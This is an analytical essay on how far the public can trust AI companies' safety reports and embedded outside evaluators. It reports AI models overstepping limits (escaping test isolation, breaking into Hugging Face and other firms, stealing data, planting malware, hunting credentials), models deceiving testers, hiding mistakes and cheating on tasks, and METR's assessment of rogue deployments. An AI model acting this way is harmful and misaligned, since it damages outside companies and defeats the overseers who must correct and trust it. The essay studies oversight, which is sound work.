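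Above all, the reviewers could grade a company's policy for handling bad results but could not see the results. The index therefore provides little information about r, because a company could earn a good grade for its reporting policy and still withhold its most important finding.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety evaluation. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to measure its full extent. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they did so while looking for the answers to the test.

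Freedman and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public knows about this incident only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, which gave the company its own reasons to investigate. But Hugging Face could not have seen what happened inside OpenAI, and might not have found out that the intruders were AI models being tested.

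Their argument fits Anthropic's case much better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malicious software at another, and nobody had noticed at the time. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet about what it found, the public would probably never have known.

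Freedman and Hadfield are promoting a remedy. Freedman runs Fathom, which supports a bill in Congress to license independent bodies to check companies' safety frameworks. Still, the facts they describe are a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on voluntary disclosure.

In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Its models had variously hidden mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to the public internet, and passed messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest happened the previous October. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the company had lacked some necessary security controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

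OpenAI also introduced a procedure for future incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually involving other companies, will take longer. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

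These deadlines are an improvement on 11 months. But OpenAI decides whether something counts as an incident and how complex it is, and legal or security obligations can still delay the details. The most serious cases are likely to involve other companies, so many of them will have no fixed deadline. Appeals go to the company's own senior leadership, who have the strongest commercial reasons to keep quiet.

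Government investigators can demand records that a company would rather keep private. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both actions came after the companies' disclosures.

### Releases that companies held back

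A safety verdict that costs a company money is more informative than one that clears its product, because few companies would give up sales over a danger they did not believe in.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

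The restriction cost Anthropic roughly two months of general sales, which is a lot in such a competitive market. Anthropic may also have benefited, because announcing that a model is too good at hacking to sell advertises how capable it is. The decision may still have been sincere, but Anthropic's willingness to report this kind of danger is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat a finding that made the model look bad.

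OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, since nobody wants to buy a model with a reputation for deceiving people. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not do so (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain said the model had shown a high level of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done.

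OpenAI had accepted other burdens that summer. In August it was adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated an earlier Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. The rating committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards. Given this record, its internal team must have delivered unwelcome news at least sometimes.

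There are three reasons not to read too much into it. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as one reason for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards. The company might behave differently in a quieter year. The commercial loss was also limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Finally, OpenAI was rewriting its framework while it assessed the first model that might be Critical. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level, but this still meant it was revising the rules with a valuable model waiting.

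The public also learned from a newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the report later the same day. OpenAI might have announced the decision anyway, since people would eventually have noticed that the model was missing. It would have had much less reason to explain if it had shelved a model that nobody outside the company was expecting.

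### Three dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies warning that the dismissals, and how OpenAI had talked about them, were discouraging staff from raising safety concerns. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

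OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak, one of the researchers, said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni, another of the researchers, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

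Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that works with outside investigators has to control what its staff share with them, and someone who cares about safety can still break a reasonable rule. But "sensitive information" could easily cover facts that are embarrassing to OpenAI and important to METR. The public would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches by people in other jobs.

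The dismissals could lower r even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because other employees do not know the details and some will decide it is safer to tell an evaluator less. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had a similar worry about reporting undue pressure. OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting someone independent review the case and publish a conclusion.

The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first group of embedded evaluators in November. The evaluators' work will depend partly on how free employees feel to talk to them.

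### Findings that nobody outside can see

Outsiders can't reliably estimate r by counting the good and bad episodes, because they see releases, announced delays and disclosed accidents, but not the full set of findings from which these came.

Suppose two companies each release 20 models and publicly hold back two others. At the first company, tests found serious problems only in the two models it held back, so it acted on every bad finding. At the second, tests found serious problems in six models, and executives released four of them anyway. The second company acted on only a third of its bad findings, and a fifth of its released models have serious problems that its staff know about. The two companies have identical public records until something goes wrong.

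The episodes of 2026 differ in how much their discovery depended on the company:

| Episode | How the public learned of it | Who outside the company could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Critics read OpenAI's safety report | Nobody, without that report |
| Mythos Preview restriction | Anthropic announced it | The organisations with access |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI disclosed it | Hugging Face, in part |
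| Anthropic's three break-ins | Anthropic searched its records and disclosed them | The victims, had they noticed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A newspaper reported it and OpenAI confirmed it | Anyone who was expecting the release |
| OpenAI's six further incidents | OpenAI disclosed them | Probably nobody, in most cases |

Accidents with a victim outside the company are the most likely to become public, but a bad test result usually has no victim. If a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen during an internal test, and the company releases the model with weak safeguards, no outside security team will notice anything odd.

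Some warning signs are never reported. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning. Those records would not include a worrying transcript that a tester put down to a software fault, or a follow-up experiment that the team dropped to meet a launch date. Karnofsky described pressure to conclude that a model lacked dangerous abilities. A team could give in to that pressure by stopping its tests a little early, and a whistleblower would then have no suppressed report to leak.

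Some of the good work safety teams do is also hidden. When a team spots a problem halfway through training and the builders fix it, the public sees only an ordinary release. A team that did this every month might look less impressive than one that let problems build up until it had to cancel a launch, so counting cancelled launches could underrate the best teams. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the hidden successes outnumber the hidden failures.

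OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing certain frontier training runs. Its guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents. If companies had to record every planned test, its result and any decision to drop it, an investigator could later work out how many bad findings there were and what happened to them. Outside readers would gain little from these records if only the company could open them.

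## What outside reviewers found in companies' safety reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to some of its internal records, and METR has published its opinion of the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews are the most direct evidence of how far to trust a developer's judgments about safety, because METR checked Anthropic's claims using material the public cannot see.

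### The pilot review of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's pilot report was about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might poison its successors' training data or deliberately do poor safety research. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it had done on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

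METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took from August to October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that had to be true for the report's argument to work.

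One item on the checklist covered the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they answer. Testers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but it is weaker evidence if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic first replied that the reasoning had faced negligible pressure of this kind from training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to mislead METR. The people who answered the checklist apparently did not know an important fact about how their own company had trained the model, and learned it only because an outsider asked.

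METR's final review listed nine minor objections and three significant ones, meaning objections that cast real doubt on a claim but did not change the overall conclusion:

- Opus 4 could have bad tendencies that never appeared in its written reasoning.
- It might recognise tests and behave better in them, to a greater extent than Anthropic had allowed for.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

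METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

METR had to take some of the evidence on trust. Anthropic estimated the increase in effective computing power between an earlier model and Opus 4. The estimate helped to show that Opus 4's abilities had not jumped, but METR could not directly verify it. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished the review. That employee's account broadly matched the answers.

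### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic made the same claim about a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, another draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It considered all five cuts reasonable but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, with stronger reservations than before.

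METR doubted that Anthropic's behavioural tests were sensitive enough. The tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but they relied heavily on artificial scenarios that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise. Other testing had found misbehaviour that these tests missed. METR recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it used different set-ups and checks for the two models. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its tests. METR marked its agreement with that claim as "uncertain".

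METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that none of them believed better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But Anthropic's system card reported that three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five. METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, and it worried that they might have felt pressure to do so.

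Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's other objections. In one answer, Anthropic said that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at the task than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

METR added that it was more confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it had to decide whether to release the model. It is also weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, or against sabotage that takes months to have an effect.

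Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR wrote a second review that dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original version. This is good practice, because anyone who saw only the revised report would overestimate how well Anthropic's internal process worked without outside help.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

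In May 2026, METR published a review that focused on the same survey. The review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The concern is that AI could do scientific work without people and so speed up the development of weapons or more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its models had become too capable for most of its tests of this ability, so it relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

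METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several flaws in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, based on the survey questions and summaries of follow-up conversations that Anthropic shared. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 would have chosen it even if they had each believed there was a 40 per cent chance, which would be alarming. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a level that called for stricter safeguards. It put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". It followed up only with employees who had given worrying answers, so those who had given reassuring answers had no such occasion to reconsider.

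One of those five people did not directly answer the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" from what the survey asked, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative. METR (2026) called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

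The miscount was small. It matters more that almost a third of the participants first gave an alarming answer, and Anthropic's summary made the group sound unanimous. METR saw no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had read only summaries of them. METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. Even a reviewer with private access can repeat a company's error if it does not ask for the underlying records.

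Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR also pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate" to establish this and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field.

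### Four companies at once

In those reviews, METR checked arguments that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI agents.

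METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious attempts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved.

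The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove their own unpublished information from it. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR also allowed any company to leave without the public being told, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, the public would have seen the same report on four companies, and the industry would have looked safer than it was. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the terms prevent readers from ruling it out. Dye's theory of disclosure predicts that a company with bad news would use the option to leave.

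METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it stands by its conclusions.

Leaving out a claim you cannot properly defend is ordinary caution. The lack of comparisons between companies is a bigger loss, because no company's own team can make them. A regulator who read the report would learn that the industry had a problem but not which company most needed attention. In the earlier formula, METR's r, the share of bad findings it reports, was probably high but a little below 1. METR disclosed this, so readers can at least adjust for it.

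### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the study. METR had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

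Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. At that pace, one year brings as much progress as two years did before. The estimate depends a good deal on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
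| Main analysis of Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of it by October, but said this figure was very uncertain and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

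METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

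In the pilot review a year earlier, Anthropic's redactions were small, and METR judged that publishing the missing details would add little or nothing to safety or transparency. This time the redactions removed much of the support for the main finding. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because competitors would value a description of what makes research faster, and faster research at other laboratories could itself be dangerous. But as models do more of the research, more of the evidence about this danger will be commercially sensitive.

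The chair of the British House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report, even to the committee. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

People are already drawing large conclusions from the study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, perhaps less than a year away. If he is right, governments have very little time to prepare. To judge his claim, they would want to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed.

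The study also gave METR a basis for checking Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

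METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters more in practice than the earlier ones, because a threshold is supposed to prompt a company to act before the risk becomes high.

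METR reviewed another section of the August report, on misalignment, much less thoroughly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review is unlikely to uncover false premises, though it can find bad arguments.

### How much METR's agreement tells us

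In the pilot, the Opus 4.6 review and both reviews on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. This is limited reassurance about Anthropic's judgement, because an honest judge and a biased one would both say that a fairly safe model is safe. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a model were found to be too dangerous to use.

The reviews are more informative about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning. A company can reach the right answer with a weak argument while its models are not capable enough to do much damage, but the same method may fail on a stronger model. Using a survey that cannot distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 40 per cent chance probably did no harm for Opus 4.6, because other evidence showed that the model was far from replacing researchers. The same survey would be a poor way to detect the first model that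 can replace them.

Reviewers need more access to find some mistakes than others. Anyone who compared Anthropic's sabotage report with its system card could have seen that "0 of 16" left out five people's original answers. Discovering the missing answer, or the pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning, took private questions and a company willing to investigate them. Even then, METR could not fully check the estimates of computing power or the follow-up conversations. A company that wanted to deceive METR would have concentrated on facts like these.

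A reviewer also starts from what the company chose to record and share, so METR would probably never have learned of a worrying result that nobody wrote down. Interviews could help, but one conversation in the pilot and about 15 in the 2026 study cover only a small part of a large company. We therefore can't determine r for Anthropic's internal safety team from these reviews.

There are also only four of these reviews. Even if METR would overturn half of all company verdicts, it would agree with four randomly chosen ones about one time in 16. These four weren't chosen randomly, since Anthropic volunteered for them and could have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews. A more secretive company might have worse arguments, and nobody has checked them in this way. The mistakes METR found at Anthropic are not evidence that Anthropic is less careful than its competitors, since it exposed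 far more of its reasoning to criticism.

METR has studied other companies, but mostly through its own tests. For instance, its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed the model's risks before release. Such work can show whether a model is dangerous, but it does not test whether the developer's written argument is sound.

Relying on a single reviewer is another problem, because METR's staff may share assumptions with the people they review and they applied much the same method each time. Some of their judgements, such as the 80 per cent figure, are subjective, and they did not all agree about the pace of progress. If Anthropic gave the same private material to a second group, and that group reached its conclusions without talking to METR, the public would learn how much the conclusions depend on the reviewer. Anthropic would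 have to trust more people with its secrets, but it would not have to publish any more of them.

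## The terms on which outsiders are let in

METR could examine Anthropic's reasoning only because Anthropic agreed to answer its questions. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised outsiders much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that his company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter, welcomed similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

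Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it. This is a much weaker promise than employee-like access, since a company could arguably keep it by lending a finished model to an evaluator for a week.

Both promises went beyond what evaluators had been getting. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts at the time. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything, and OpenAI said it checked their drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. Confidential information included the output of unreleased models, anything evaluators discovered by using them, and the terms of the contract, so evaluators needed permission even to tell readers what restrictions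 they had worked under.

### What the new agreements allow

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

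A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models covertly work against their developer. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

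Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. A dash in the table does not mean that the contract lacks such a term.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months | Two assessments planned | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Models and records | Much the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records | Samples from one training run, with its monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Models' inner workings |
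| Talking to staff | About 15 interviews in the autumn study | Freely only with staff OpenAI has approved | – | Not among the listed terms | Works for OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | None for the autumn study, but free use of models | – | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | – |
| Who approves the evaluator's staff | – | – | – | OpenAI | – |
| Redaction | Anthropic, within preset categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may request it for any non-public information | OpenAI, for confidential information |
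| Results on internal models | Anthropic can redact but not veto | One report will cover internal use | – | Transluce may not publish them | – |
| Appeal | – | – | – | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | – |

Goodfire's arrangement is the least like outside judgement, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

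In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but that its public report can cover only released models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can delay a release. For internal models, r, the share of bad findings that the judge reports, could therefore be close to 1 for that committee and zero for the public. This gap is serious because the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing.

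In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research describes an unusual rule under which it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

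That last right is valuable because, in Dye's theory, a company can safely hide bad news when outsiders don't know whether any news exists. Transluce can likewise publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. With these rights, evaluators can show readers where to be suspicious, even when the facts themselves stay hidden.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix findings first. Such delays are normal for security holes, because publishing a way around a safeguard helps attackers until the safeguard is repaired. They are harder to justify for a finding that a model deceived its testers, which gives attackers little help. A delay in that case might only let the company release the model before buyers hear about the problem.

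### How OpenAI's pilot compares with its pledge

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI had not delivered employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can talk substantively, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

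That rule is worrying because it applies to employees who come forward on their own. Someone who has seen a manager dismiss an alarming result may not want OpenAI to know they contacted the evaluator, especially after the October firings. One researcher who was fired said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. An evaluator who can interview only approved staff may never learn which questions to ask.

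OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for the safety claims under review.

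The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the pilot and considers the evaluators credible and their questions valuable. Both his criticism and his welcome seem right, since the terms are much better than those of 2025, when OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but clearly worse than what Altman promised.

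### What deeper access costs

Evaluators have good reason to want to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally, and those risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. An evaluator can't assess those procedures by sending prompts to a model.

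An evaluator who reads training records learns secrets that competitors and spies would want, so the company has to worry about the evaluator's security as well as its own. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. An attacker who broke into a team with employee-like access could get much more.

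The company therefore insists on redaction, and the more the evaluator has seen, the more there is to redact. Anthropic's redactions were small in METR's 2025 pilot, but covered most of the key evidence in the November 2026 study. Apollo argues that an outsider can make a developer's claims more credible by reviewing secret material and publishing only the conclusion. This works if the conclusion follows plainly from the evidence. But METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, and readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

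Deeper access also makes the evaluator more dependent on its host. A team that spends two months learning how Anthropic's internal tools work can no longer use most of what it learned if Anthropic ends the arrangement. An evaluator that tests only public models can keep testing them as an ordinary customer after a quarrel.

The earlier formula shows how much this dependence would have to reduce reporting before embedding left readers worse off. Suppose an outsider detects 60 per cent of unsafe models and reports every bad finding, so that readers hear about 60 of every 100 unsafe models. If embedding raises detection to 85 per cent, readers are better off as long as the evaluator reports more than about 71 per cent of what it finds. But readers can't tell whether it reports 95 per cent of its findings or 50.

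Evaluators also risk exposing their own secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluators need to keep some test questions private. A developer that recorded those questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the model's scores. Transluce plans to use some of its own tests while working at OpenAI, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides.

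### The evaluators' own conditions

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They set out five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
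- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Any redaction should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that will survive such conclusions.
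- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they would gain if companies accepted the conditions. That is a reason to check the conditions on their merits, and most of them are sound. The House committee's findings about Boeing support the fourth condition, and the Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors in a way the factory can't control.

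OpenAI's terms with Transluce meet some of these conditions. Transluce has editorial control, takes no payment and can go directly to the board committee. But OpenAI can request redaction of any "non-public information", which could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce also can't publish results on internal models and doesn't have an employee's access. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer, especially on access. Anthropic agreed in advance on the categories it may redact, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Giving that decision to a neutral arbitrator would be a modest improvement, since the arbitrator would need to see only the disputed passages.

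The letter recommends that companies increasingly standardise and enforce such conditions, and gives the AEF-1 standard as an example. Transluce, METR and SecureBio adopted it early. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of the OpenAI pilot, which should make its report easier to compare with others. Readers can use better documentation to judge how much to discount a verdict, but it doesn't give the evaluator any more freedom.

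### Friends, funding and the power to leave

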